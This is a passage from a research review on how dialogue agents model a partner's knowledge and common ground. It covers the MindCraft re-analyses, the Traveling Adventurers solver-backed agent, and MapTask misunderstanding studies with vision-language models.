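2. find its partner's missing knowledge, *E* \ *E*ⱼ, by considering each edge in its *own* plan and deciding whether the partner lacks it.

Here is a small plan modelled on one of theirs, with six materials. Nobody has to make *b*, *e* or *f*.

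| Material | Ingredients | Does Ana know? | Does Ben know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (the goal) | *b* and *c* | Yes | Yes |
| *c* | *d* and *e* | No | Yes |
| *d* | *e* and *f* | Yes | No |

Six materials allow 6 × 5 = 30 possible edges. Ana knows four of them, so for the first task she has 26 candidates, and two are correct (*d* to *c* and *e* to *c*). For the second task she considers only her own four edges, and again two are correct (*e* to *d* and *f* to *d*). With ten materials there would be 90 possible edges, while her own list would grow only as fast as the recipe.

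The difference greatly affects the scores. Suppose Ana ignores the conversation and marks every candidate as missing. On the first task, her F1 is 2 × 2 / (26 + 2), or about 14. On the second, it is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or about 67, which is nearly five times as high.

### The gains reported in 2023

Bara and colleagues trained their networks in stages. The first stage deals with *dialogue moves*, which are labels for what a message does, such as asking for a recipe or admitting that one doesn't know it. The second learns to answer the questions about the partner's mental state. The third predicts the missing edges and can use the vectors that the earlier networks compute internally (the "mental-state features").

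Dialogue moves helped with the questions about mental states. Compared with the best network without them, scores rose from 53.7 to 59.3 for completed tasks, from 49.4 to 57.6 for the partner's knowledge (about the same as the players' score), and from 6.6 to 14.9 for the current task.

For the missing edges, the results were as follows.

| Extra input to the network | F1, own missing edges | F1, partner's missing edges |
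|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 71.3 |
| Dialogue moves | 16.7 | 71.4 |
| Completed-task features | 20.4 | 72.5 |
| Knowledge features | 19.0 | 74.4 |
| Current-task features | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| Current-task features and dialogue moves | 19.8 | 75.0 |
| All of these | 17.4 | 73.5 |

Bara and colleagues conclude that modelling both the partner's dialogue moves and their mental states improves the predictions. The table supports this better for mental states than for dialogue moves. Dialogue moves made no difference on their own and added only half a point when combined with the current-task features, although they may have helped indirectly by improving the features.

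The gains from the features are modest. Surprisingly, the features that helped most came from the network that predicted the partner's current task, which scored only about 15 on that prediction, compared with 46 for people. If these features helped because they contained the partner's intentions, one would expect the network to have predicted those intentions better.

Bara and colleagues also found that predictions about the partner's missing edges improved as a game went on, and that networks with the extra inputs changed their predictions less often. They count this stability as an advantage for an agent that works with people. It suits this task because the correct edges are always those the partner lacked at the *start* of the game, even though the main test comes at the end. If Ana tells Ben halfway through how to make *d*, an agent that tracked Ben's knowledge properly would conclude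 that he now lacks nothing, and it would be marked wrong. The task therefore measures how well a network can reconstruct the private information each player began with, rather than how well it knows what they have in common now.

Bara and colleagues recommend, based on the large gap between the two columns, that an agent tell its partner what knowledge the partner probably lacks and prompt the partner to do the same. The advice may be good, but the scores alone don't show that a partner's missing knowledge is easier to infer than one's own, because an agent that marks everything in the small example would show a similar gap.

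### A shorter list of candidates

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition*, re-examined these results after processing the plan as a graph and using game-specific constraints to narrow the candidates for an agent's own missing knowledge. Their graph network gives each material a vector, passes information between connected materials (much as DynoNet did between nodes), and scores each candidate edge from the vectors at its two ends and a summary of the game.

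Such a shortcut is possible because when the game removes part of a recipe, it removes all the ingredients of a material at once. If Ana knows that *b*, *e* and *f* need no recipe, then *c* must be the material whose recipe she lacks, and only the five edges leading into *c* are left to consider.

| Ana's task | Candidates | Correct | F1 if she marks all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own missing edges, all pairs | 26 | 2 | 14 |
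| Own missing edges, only those into *c* | 5 | 2 | 57 |
| Ben's missing edges | 4 | 2 | 67 |

Ana's score quadruples without her reading any messages. The real gain was smaller but still large. When Bortoletto and colleagues reran the 2023 code, the older network scored about 28 on predicting its own missing knowledge, and their new one about 58. In their comparison, the gain came from the task constraints, not the new network design.

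The benefit of mental-state features almost disappeared at the same time. The table compares the scores published in 2023 with those of the new network. Both networks also received dialogue moves in every row.

| Mental-state features | Own missing edges, 2023 | Own missing edges, 2024 | Partner's missing edges, 2023 | Partner's missing edges, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 57.6 | 71.4 | 56.2 |
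| Completed tasks | 20.4 | 58.0 | 71.3 | 56.5 |
| Knowledge | 20.1 | 58.4 | 74.3 | 55.5 |
| Current task | 19.8 | 57.9 | 75.0 | 56.5 |
| All three | 17.4 | 57.1 | 73.5 | 56.6 |

No feature changes the new network's score by as much as a point, and repeated training runs of the same network differed by about a point. Bortoletto and colleagues found that the benefit also shrank for the older network, so their new design did not cause the decrease.

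The new network is worse at the second task, however. It scores about 56 on the partner's missing edges, while the older network scored about 66 when Bortoletto and colleagues reran it and 71 to 75 in the published results. They correctly report that the gap between the two tasks narrowed, but this is partly because performance on the easier task fell.

The rerun also raises doubt about the original gains. Bortoletto and colleagues used the official code with its default settings and got about 28 where the 2023 paper reports at most 21, and about 66 where it reports more than 71. They contacted the original researchers, who could not explain the difference or supply their trained models. The features added 3 or 4 points in 2023, less than the difference between these two attempts to train what should be the same network.

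### Three tests of what the features contain

A feature might help for reasons unrelated to beliefs, for instance because it records how far a game has progressed or how much the players have talked. Bortoletto and colleagues ran three further analyses to check for this.

If mental-state features help because they capture what the partner believes, they should help most in games where the network predicts those beliefs well. For each game, Bortoletto and colleagues compared the network's score on the mental-state questions with how much the features improved its prediction of missing edges. The correlation was below 0.3 for all three kinds of question and both tasks, and never close to statistically significant. In some games, the features improved the result even though the network answered every mental-state question wrong. In one of these games, the network scored zero on the question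 about the partner's current task, yet the features from that question raised its score for the partner's missing edges by about 10 points.

That game is hard to explain if the features work by representing intentions. The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If the 160 games follow the same split as the original 100, there are only 32 test games. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value between about −0.2 and 0.5.

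A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors to see what information they contain. Bortoletto and colleagues trained one probe to answer the mental-state questions from the mental-state features, and another to answer them from the vectors of networks trained only to find missing edges, with no questions about beliefs. The mental-state features worked reasonably well, especially for completed tasks. But the other networks' vectors did about as well on the partner's knowledge and better on the current task.

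Bortoletto and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Either the mental-state features mostly encode patterns in the data that correlate with the right answers, or a theory of mind emerges on its own when a network learns to find missing edges. They favour the first. Both teams of researchers also point out that whether the partner knows how to make *d* overlaps with whether the partner lacks the edges into *d*. A network that learns to answer one question will learn something about the other. A third possibility is therefore that the features contain real information about the partner's knowledge but add nothing, because the network has already learned it elsewhere.

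Finally, Bortoletto and colleagues replaced the learned features with the players' actual answers, which should help most if beliefs help at all. The new network scored 58.2 on its own missing edges without the answers and between 58.2 and 58.6 with them. On the partner's missing edges, it scored 51.5 without them and between 51.0 and 52.2 with them.

The only improvement was in the older network's score for the partner's missing edges, which rose from 60.9 to exactly 66.0 with every combination of answers. The gain was the same whether the network was given what the partner was making or what they had finished, so it was almost certainly not using the content of the answers. It may have started to mark nearly every edge as missing, which would also score in the sixties in Ana's case.

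The test that uses the true answers is the best of the three, because its result doesn't depend on whether the network had learned to infer the partner's beliefs. But the answers cover very little of the plan. An average game has four pop-ups, which yield about four pairs of answers about knowledge, and each pair concerns one material in a recipe that has five to ten. The answers also describe what a player believed at that moment, while the task is to work out what the player lacked at the start.

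### What this leaves of the original claim

Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the learned features more likely reflect "latent patterns in the data with no perceivable link to ToM" (theory of mind). This seems right for the 2023 gains, which were small, disappeared with a better list of candidates, and had no visible connection to how accurately the network modelled the partner. As with MindDial's gain on MutualFriends, a better baseline made the partner model unnecessary.

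It doesn't follow that estimating a partner's beliefs is useless in this game. All the networks watched recordings of people, and none of them could send a message or place a block. The main reason to know that Ben lacks the recipe for *d* is to tell him, and in a recording he hears about it whenever his human partner happened to mention it. An agent could predict the missing edges perfectly and leave the course of the game unchanged. Another, with a rougher estimate, might save several minutes by speaking up early. Neither the 2023 study nor the re-examination measured how fast a pair finished or whether it finished at all. (The agents in Traveling Adventurers do act on their record of what the partner knows.)

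The networks were also small and learned from very few games. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest starting from a language model that already has general knowledge. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), researchers had language models annotate beliefs, commitments and goals in recorded conversations between a searcher and a remote director, so the models were again reading a conversation rather than taking part in it. The researchers describe the models' abilities as "limited but measurable".

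### When the agent takes part

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers in a simulated kitchen with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. In half of the conditions, the agent had a module that inferred the person's state from their actions and messages and adjusted the agent's behaviour accordingly. The module did not significantly change the team's performance, but it made people feel better understood. They judged this mainly by whether the agent's actions fitted theirs, and less by what it wrote. Teams in which both sides could send messages performed worse than the others, and most participants found messages a burden in a real-time game.

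Players in that kitchen can see most of what matters, much as MindCraft players can mostly see which tasks have been completed. Neither kitchen player has half a recipe that the other needs, so a partner model has less to contribute there than it would in MindCraft.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested more directly whether better prediction of beliefs improves interaction. They applied four methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B that raise language models' scores on theory-of-mind tests, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about the characters' beliefs. In simulated conversations about mathematics, programming and document editing, none of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement. GPT-4o's best overall gain on one set of questions was 0.25 points, from 83.18 to 83.43. The methods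 did significantly improve GPT-4o's replies in counselling conversations, which depend heavily on responding to someone's state of mind. Both models are now old, and a mathematics problem contains little that only the user knows, but this is another case in which answering questions about beliefs better did not make a model a better partner on a practical task.

In the household experiment by Szlatincsán and colleagues, predicting the partner's next action usually lowered success. This suggests that using a partner model during a task can do harm, since an agent may leave part of the task undone if it wrongly expects its partner to do it. The experiment also shows how easily scores can overstate a partner model's accuracy. The agents' accuracy in predicting the type of action fell by more than a third when the researchers stopped giving credit for naming what the partner was already doing.

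*Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) describes MINDcraft, a live platform for language-model agents in Minecraft that has a similar name but comes from a different project. Agents there performed up to 15% worse when they had to communicate detailed plans, so even exchanging a plan was difficult. To settle the question from 2023, an experiment would give such agents the split recipes of the original game and compare an agent that chooses its messages by what it thinks its partner lacks with one that sends its whole recipe at the start. The second agent would be hard to beat because a recipe has only 7 to 11 steps.

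## Traveling Adventurers: recording what the partner knows

The MindCraft networks processed recorded games, so their inferences about a partner could not affect play. Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller (2025), in *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game*, built an agent that keeps a written record of its partner's private information and uses that record to decide what to propose.

In the game Traveling Adventurers, a wizard has trapped two players in parallel versions of the same house. Both see the same six rooms, with a hallway between every two, but the coins in each hallway differ between versions, and players see only their own coins. To escape, they must agree by typed chat on one route that starts in the living room, visits every other room once and returns. Their score is the total that both collect. This is the travelling salesman problem, except that the players maximise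 coins instead of minimising distance, and each has only part of the data.

A solution is *correct* if both players submit the same route and it visits every room once before returning. It is *optimal* if no other correct route collects more coins. The table shows the board from an example game in the agents' prompts, with Ana's coins first and Ben's second.

| | Empty room | Bathroom | Kitchen | Children's room | Attic |
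|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 6 + 5 | 4 + 3 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 6 | 5 + 2 |
| Empty room | – | 3 + 4 | 1 + 6 | 2 + 1 | 6 + 3 |
| Bathroom | – | – | 5 + 2 | 4 + 5 | 3 + 6 |
| Kitchen | – | – | – | 6 + 3 | 2 + 4 |
| Children's room | – | – | – | – | 1 + 1 |

Here are four correct routes on this board, each starting and ending in the living room.

| How the players choose | Route | Coins |
|---|---|---|
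| Best for Ana alone | Empty room, attic, kitchen, children's room, bathroom | 51 |
| Best for Ben alone | Children's room, bathroom, attic, kitchen, empty room | 49 |
| Richest hallway for the pair at each step | Empty room, attic, bathroom, children's room, kitchen | 50 |
| Best for the pair | Empty room, attic, bathroom, kitchen, children's room | 52 |

Only the last is optimal. There are just 60 possible routes if direction doesn't matter, so a program with both sets of numbers can check them all in an instant. A person would struggle to find the best one even with all the numbers.

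### What the agent writes down

The full agent is *neurosymbolic*, meaning that it combines a neural network (here OpenAI's GPT-4o) with ordinary programs that work on explicit symbols. On each turn it does the following:

1. GPT-4o reads the partner's message and adds any new coin values to a list called Partner's Coins. An entry looks like "living room, empty room, 5".
2. A program turns both players' known coins and the agreed part of the route into an optimisation problem. An exact solver, Gurobi, returns the best route that begins with the agreed part. Coins that the partner has not mentioned count as zero.
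3. GPT-4o receives all of this, writes down a thought and a list of actions (such as *suggest*, *reject*, *ask* or *inform*), and then writes the message. The partner sees only the message.
4. If the actions include *visit*, the program adds that room to a list called Visited and removes it from a list called Remaining.

The agent records a coin value as soon as Ben mentions it, without anyone confirming it. But a room needs two agreements, which the prompt calls *agree-inner* (the agent's own) and *agree-outer* (the partner's). Once the agent has both for the same step, it may write *visit*, and the room then counts as common ground. GPT-4o has to judge from Ben's wording whether he has agreed, and the record doesn't distinguish a casual "ok" from a careful restatement.

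Suppose the agent plays Ana on the board above. The dialogue is invented, but the routes are what an exact solver would return.

Ben opens with "hi, what should we do?" Partner's Coins is empty, so the solver returns the best route for Ana alone. The agent suggests the empty room, mentions that it would get 6 coins on the way, and asks what Ben would get.

Ben replies, "5, so fine by me. I'd get 6 to the children's room, 3 to the bathroom and 2 to the attic." The agent stores the four values, and the solver switches to the 52-coin route, although it has only four of Ben's fifteen values. Ben has also accepted the empty room, so the agent adds it to Visited and suggests the attic next.

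"3 for me," Ben writes. "Kitchen would be 6, but ok." The agent stores two more values. The solver's route stays the same, the attic is added to Visited, and the pair continue until they return to the living room.

The solver's ratings are only as accurate as the record. If the agent had missed Ben's 6 coins for the children's room, the solver would have rated two other routes as equally good, even though they are worth 51 and 45 coins.

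### Tracking or optimising?

Jeknić and colleagues built the agent in stages and ran 100 self-play games with each version. Their baseline is GPT-4o with its own coins, a list of its past actions and an example dialogue.

| Agent | What it adds | Correct | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 71% | 28% |
| Coin-Tracking | Partner's Coins | 65% | 25% |
| State-Tracking | Visited and Remaining, in place of the list of actions | 86% | 17% |
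| Problem-Solving | The solver | 98% | 45% |

Recording the partner's coins did not help on its own. Both scores fell slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Recording the agreed rooms raised the share of correct routes by 21 points, because the earlier agents often forgot which rooms they still had to visit. Adding the solver raised it by another 12 points. The solver also accounts for the whole gain in optimal routes, since the two tracking stages together had lowered the share of optimal routes from 28% to 17%.

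The record of Ben's coins is still useful, because the solver needs it to find a joint optimum. Jeknić and colleagues did not test a version with the solver but without Partner's Coins, which would have shown how much the record helps. They also did not test the solver with a perfect record.

They describe the baseline as struggling to track its partner's knowledge. In one published example, the agent had told its partner a single coin value but then reasoned that it had already given all four values from the living room. This false belief is second-order because it concerns what the partner has heard. Partner's Coins cannot correct it, because that list stores only what the partner has told the agent. The next version dropped the list of past actions, which had included what the agent told its partner. The full agent therefore records Ben's coins but not what Ben knows about Ana's.

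Jeknić and colleagues suggest that the coin record improved abilities that had no direct effect on the two scores. That is possible, but they do not report how accurate the record was or how often each version forgot something.

Other errors had less to do with memory. One agent calculated that its partner's preferred first step would earn the pair 9 coins and its own would earn 11, but still agreed to its partner's. GPT-4 had also tended to agree with its partner in OneCommon.

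The example dialogues in the prompts may also help explain why the State-Tracking agent found optimal routes less often than the baseline. Language models tend to imitate their examples. The baseline's example ends with the 52-coin route, while the State-Tracking example ends with the 50-coin route, which takes the richest hallway at each step. The coin values in one published self-play game also match the example's board, so the baseline may have had the optimal route in its prompt in some test games. The experimenters drew each game's board from a set of six, so this would affect only about one game in six, but that could still matter because the optimal-route rate fell by only 11 points.

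Even with an exact solver, more than half of the self-play games ended with a suboptimal route. The agents usually agreed on one room at a time, as in their example dialogues. The solver has to keep every room already in Visited, even those chosen when the agent knew few of its partner's coins. Counting unknown coins as zero also makes a hallway that Ben hasn't mentioned look empty, when it may hold 6 of his coins. This record contains either a number or nothing, whereas the later OneCommon agents kept probabilities for what a partner might see.

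### Results with people

Jeknić and colleagues then recruited people online to play 50 games with the baseline and 50 with the full agent, without telling them that their partner was a program. Each pair's score was the percentage of possible routes that their route beat.

| Agent | Finished | Scored 90 or more | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | 26% | 10% |
| Full agent | 76% | 32% | 20% |

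The paper's introduction highlights the 32%, but only 20% of the full agent's games with people ended with an optimal route. A score of 90 is much easier to reach than an optimal route. On the example board, the 50-coin route scores about 93 because it beats 56 of the 60 possible routes, and the players can find it without planning ahead. The full agent's lead is also uncertain, since it is only 10 optimal games against 5, and 16 high scores against 13.

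Part of the drop from 45% in self-play comes from games that never finished, mostly because the person did not click the submit button or hardly wrote anything. Of the 38 finished games, 10 (26%) were optimal. People also played on newly generated boards with up to 10 coins per hallway, while the self-play games used six boards that the researchers had made by hand. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of a human partner.

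The agent also cannot handle people changing their minds. In one game, it said that the pair had already visited the playroom and suggested going on to the garden. The person objected that this wasn't the best path, proposed going from the kitchen to the attic instead, and offered to "reset the graph". The agent again suggested going from the playroom to the garden. Its list accurately recorded what the two had once agreed, but the playroom was no longer common ground once the person withdrew their acceptance, and the agent has no action that removes a room from Visited.

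### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun Traveling Adventurers with a model newer than GPT-4o. The closest later experiment is in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In one task, two copies of a model plan a menu, and each sees only some of the ingredients and one guest's tastes. In another, three copies divide up ten jobs, and each sees its own resources and part of the shared ones. The agents estimate the full situation from the conversation and can pass their estimate to an exact solver.

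Wang and colleagues scored both the solver's last answer and the agents' final decision as percentages of the best possible result. The solver makes no mistakes of its own, so a score below 100% for its answer means the agent's estimate was wrong.

| Model and task | Solver's last answer | Final decision | Decisions identical to the solver's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, menu | 94.2 | 93.1 | 86% |
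| GPT-5.1, jobs | 96.7 | 76.1 | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, menu | 94.2 | 89.8 | 71% |
| GLM-4.7, jobs | 78.1 | 64.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, menu | 42.3 | 25.3 | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, jobs | 58.6 | 52.5 | 22% |

GPT-5.1 estimated the situation well, but on the jobs task it ignored the solver every time, did its own arithmetic and lost about 20 points. Wang and colleagues had turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which probably hurt the arithmetic. Qwen lost most of its points before the solver ran, because its estimates were poor. In Traveling Adventurers, GPT-4o could have the same problem as GPT-5.1, since it receives the solver's route as advice and may depart from it. Jeknić and colleagues do not report how often it did.

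Other comparisons favour explicit records over a language model alone. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, found that giving agents an explicit record of their beliefs improved both their performance in a cooperative text game and their inferences about teammates. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, used a simulated kitchen to test an agent that keeps probabilities for who is doing which job and sends a message when it is too uncertain. It finished its orders, while a language model choosing actions directly did not complete any version of the task. As in Traveling Adventurers, the better agent had a planner as well as a record, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. When the agents could not see everything, removing the messages slowed them by 18 time steps on average,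 but there were only six trials per condition.

Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, found the opposite for records of freer conversation. They asked language models about things that speakers had mentioned earlier, identifying each by its relation to something else, as in "the sofa in the TV room". On one set of dialogues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, answered about 33% of questions correctly with the whole transcript, but about 18% with a structured record of objects, properties, relations and speakers instead. On another set, the gap was smaller, at 38% to 35%. The record lost relations between objects that the questions depended on.

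Traveling Adventurers avoids this difficulty because every fact in it consists of two room names and a number, and the designers knew that before they wrote any code. For a new task, someone would again have to choose which facts to record, write the instructions for extracting them and the rules for when the partners have agreed, write an example dialogue, and express the goal as equations a solver can handle. Designers of symbolic agents in the 1990s had to do much the same work, though a language model now converts free text into entries in the record. Jeknić and colleagues have not yet tested whether their design works for other problems or for more than six rooms.

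## MapTask: when speakers think they agree and do not

The agent in Traveling Adventurers records what its partner has accepted, but a record of this kind misses one sort of failure. Two people can both accept "the parked van" while each has a different van in mind. The HCRC MapTask, a collection of 128 recorded conversations published in 1991, makes it possible to study how often this happens. (HCRC is the Human Communication Research Centre.)

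HCRC had pairs of students do the task from Taylor's example of Doris and Fred. An instruction giver describes a route, and an instruction follower, who cannot see the giver's map, draws it. The experimenters told the speakers that the maps differed, but left them to discover where. They scored each pair by counting the one-centimetre squares between the giver's route and the one the follower drew.

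About half of the landmarks are the same on both maps. The others differ in one of three ways:

- **Name.** The same drawing is labelled "cliffs" on one map and "sandstone cliffs" on the other.
- **Existence.** The landmark is on only one map.
- **Number.** The giver's map has two parked vans, for example, and the follower's has one.

Differences in number are especially likely to mislead speakers. When the giver's map has two vans and the follower's has one, the van they share is always the one farther from the route. The giver will therefore tend to mention the nearer van, which the follower doesn't have.

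### Two interpretations for every expression

The original annotators linked each expression to a landmark by name, so the two parked vans counted as one landmark. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) instead annotated 13,077 expressions separately for the landmark the speaker meant and the one the listener thought the speaker meant.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did the annotation from the transcripts. For each expression, it answered up to five questions in order:

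1. Does the speaker only ask or deny that the landmark exists, as in "Do you have a parked van?"
2. Does the listener react to the expression at all?
3. Does the listener take it in, rather than ask "What?"
4. Does the listener link it to a particular landmark?
5. Is that landmark missing from the listener's own map, so that the listener has to imagine it?

An expression is *aligned* if both people link it to the same landmark, *misunderstood* if they link it to different ones, and *pending* if the listener has not yet linked it to anything. Existence questions also count as pending.

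One researcher checked the annotations for three whole conversations, which contained 504 expressions. GPT-5 had answered at least one of the five questions wrongly for 28 of them (5.6%). When the listener had linked an expression to a landmark, GPT-5 identified the landmarks correctly 95.5% of the time. These error rates are low, but misunderstandings are even rarer. At the rate found in the whole collection, 504 expressions would include about nine misunderstandings, too few to show how reliably GPT-5 detects them. Also, nobody asked the MapTask speakers what they had in mind, whereas the MindCraft researchers did ask their players.

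### The vast meadow

In one conversation, the giver's map has two landmarks called "vast meadow", but the follower's map has only the upper one.

The giver mentions "a meadow", meaning the lower of two, but the follower has the upper one in mind. The follower asks, "a vast meadow", and the giver repeats the phrase to confirm it. Clark and Schaefer rank word-for-word repetition as the strongest evidence of understanding, but the phrase fits both meadows, so repeating it does not reveal the misunderstanding.

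In the next turn, the follower says that this meadow is just below the blacksmiths and carpenters. The giver can now tell which meadow the follower means and switches to it, so the two are aligned.

However, the giver does not mention at this point that there are two meadows. The pair discuss an empty space halfway up the page, then the giver drops the subject with a "well anyway" and directs the follower round a bay. Twenty-eight utterances after the misunderstanding, the giver mentions "a vast meadow" again. The follower cannot place it and asks where to stop the line. The pair have repaired one expression, but the follower has apparently never learned about the second meadow, which caused the trouble.

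### How often interpretations diverge, and for how long

Of the expressions, 72.1% were aligned, 26.0% were pending and 1.8% were misunderstood. The misunderstood share was 7.1% before Li and colleagues counted pairs like "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs" as the same landmark. That seems reasonable, since such pairs share a location and the speakers usually soon agree they mean the same thing.

| Difference between the maps | Expressions | Misunderstood | Rate |
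|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Name | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| Existence | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
| Number | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |

Landmarks that appear twice on the giver's map account for 7% of the expressions but almost half of the misunderstandings. Most of the other misunderstandings involve similar landmarks, such as a "white mountain" and a "slate mountain" on the same map.

It is harder to say how long a misunderstanding lasts. Li and colleagues grouped the mentions of each landmark in a conversation into 1,665 chains and counted the turns from the first mention to the first aligned mention. Landmarks with a duplicate took the most turns. But they plot these counts without giving an average, and the counts include turns in which the follower simply hadn't found the landmark yet. In 331 chains, or about a fifth, the speakers never reached alignment, sometimes because they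 gave up on the landmark.

The speakers repaired the misunderstanding about the vast meadow in one turn. At the other extreme, an instruction giver mistook the finish for the start, and the pair misunderstood each other for nearly half of their conversation. GPT-5 did not detect this. Li and colleagues think this was partly because the model had information about both maps, which led it to treat the contradictions as noise. The true rate of misunderstandings may therefore be higher than 1.8%.

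Speakers tend to understand each other better on repeated mentions. In *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) analysed 46 of the conversations and found that 30% of first mentions were aligned, compared with 59% of second mentions and 85% from the fourth mention on. The figure for first mentions is low partly because many of them are probably existence questions. Speakers also looked at their maps slightly more, and at their partners slightly less, when an expression was aligned, but the difference was too small to be much use by itself.

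### What could be shared and what has been

A landmark on both maps is *potential* common ground, because both speakers could refer to it. It becomes *established* only once they have grounded a reference to it in the conversation. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, can tell the two kinds apart.

For each of the 13,077 expressions, a model read part of a MapTask conversation with that expression marked, and answered yes or no to whether both speakers currently meant the same landmark by it. Li and colleagues varied how much of the conversation the model saw. The shortest excerpt ran from the start of the current stretch of the route to the marked line, and the longest ran from the start of the conversation to the end of that stretch. The researchers also varied the map information, in some conditions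 replacing the pictures with written descriptions, blank grey images or maps from an unrelated pair.

The models tested were Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 and 12 billion. All are small and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The table shows results from the condition with the most dialogue for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored best overall.

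| Map information | Answered "yes" | Correct on aligned | Correct on pending | Correct on misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Giver's map only | 79.1% | 87.9% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| Follower's map only | 79.4% | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% |
| Landmark names as text | 67.5% | 75.6% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Map differences as text | 71.6% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 36.8% |
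| Blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.3% | 86.6% |
| Unrelated maps | 19.3% | 22.2% | 88.6% | 85.8% |

Giving the model both maps raised its overall accuracy from 61% to 74%, though answering "yes" every time would score 72%. All of the gain came from aligned expressions, and the model got worse at detecting when the speakers had not yet settled on a landmark. Written descriptions of the maps had much the same effect as pictures, but with blank images or unrelated maps the model answered "no" to almost everything. The shift towards "yes" therefore came from the information about the landmarks, not the presence of images.

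Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats potential common ground as if it were established. This fits the results with a single map, where the model answered "yes" too often. With both maps, its share of "yes" answers was almost exactly right (72.7% against 72.1%), but it gave some of those answers for the wrong expressions.

### Confidence and the use of dialogue

The calibration results show whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. *Expected calibration error* groups the answers by confidence and averages the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy across the groups, so a score of 0 is perfect.

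| Map information | Average confidence | Error, all expressions | Error, aligned | Error, not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.863 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| Both maps | 0.912 | 0.174 | 0.094 | 0.403 |
| Giver's map only | 0.927 | 0.172 | 0.057 | 0.484 |
| Follower's map only | 0.929 | 0.185 | 0.061 | 0.524 |

Li and colleagues regard the last column as their strongest evidence. With maps, the model was confident even where the speakers were not aligned, and it was often wrong there. But splitting the results by the correct answer can make even a well-calibrated judge look bad. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain with 80% confidence every day and it rains on 80% of days. She is perfectly calibrated, but her error on the dry days alone is 0.8. The error across all expressions avoids this problem, and it fell when the model received maps.

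Better evidence comes from comparing the model's answers with how often speakers were aligned at different stages. In conference slides from August 2026, Li and colleagues report that at first mention the model answered "yes" 55% of the time, when only 33% of the expressions were aligned. By the ninth mention, this excess had disappeared. (The 55% may be for landmarks mentioned only once in a conversation, for which their paper gives nearly the same figure.) Alignment became more common with repeated mentions, but the paper had described the bias as growing because "yes" answers also became more common.

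The model also gained less from the conversation when it had the maps. Li and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Moving from the shortest to the longest stretch of dialogue raised the score from 43.9 to 59.1 without maps, but only from 59.3 to 67.1 with both maps. The model scored about as well with both maps and the shortest stretch as it did with no maps and the longest. This suggests that it relied more on the maps than on how the conversation had gone, though the gain would also shrink if the maps and the dialogue contained some of the same information.

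The other models did not all behave like this one.

| Model | "Yes" without maps | "Yes" with both maps | Macro-F1 with both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 48.3% | 70.7% | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.8% | 22.5% | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 51.5% | 72.7% | 67.1 |
| Gemma3 4B | 27.9% | 40.0% | 51.0 |
| Gemma3 12B | 10.7% | 23.1% | 41.6 |

With maps, four of the five models answered "yes" more often, but both Gemma models still did so far too rarely. The middle Qwen model answered "yes" less often. Two models scored slightly below the 41.9 that a program would get by always answering "yes", and larger models were not consistently better. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma's poorer reading of the hand-drawn maps may explain part of the variation. It can't explain the result for the middle Qwen model, which read the landmark names best of all five.

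### Looking from one side

An agent taking part in a conversation has only its own map. In *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) used the same annotations to test whether models judge misunderstandings better from one participant's view than from both. They report that all three models they tested did.

Most of the advantage came from the simpler question of whether an expression was ambiguous, which Qwen 3.6 answered correctly 95.5% of the time with the giver's map and 72.5% with both maps. On whether the speakers meant different landmarks, its accuracy was 64.5% with the giver's map and 62.5% with both. The simpler question is still useful, because a giver can count the parked vans on its own map before mentioning one, while a follower whose map shows only one van has no sign of the ambiguity. The giver's check would address the map difference behind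 almost half of the misunderstandings. Fried and colleagues' OneCommon agent does a similar check with its simulated listener.

Overhearing may be harder than taking part, since an overhearer cannot ask which object the speaker means. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) found that models did not consistently improve as they listened to the same people repeat a task. But *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), based on 356 dialogues, found that models also failed to communicate smoothly when they took part.

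### Keeping common ground for later

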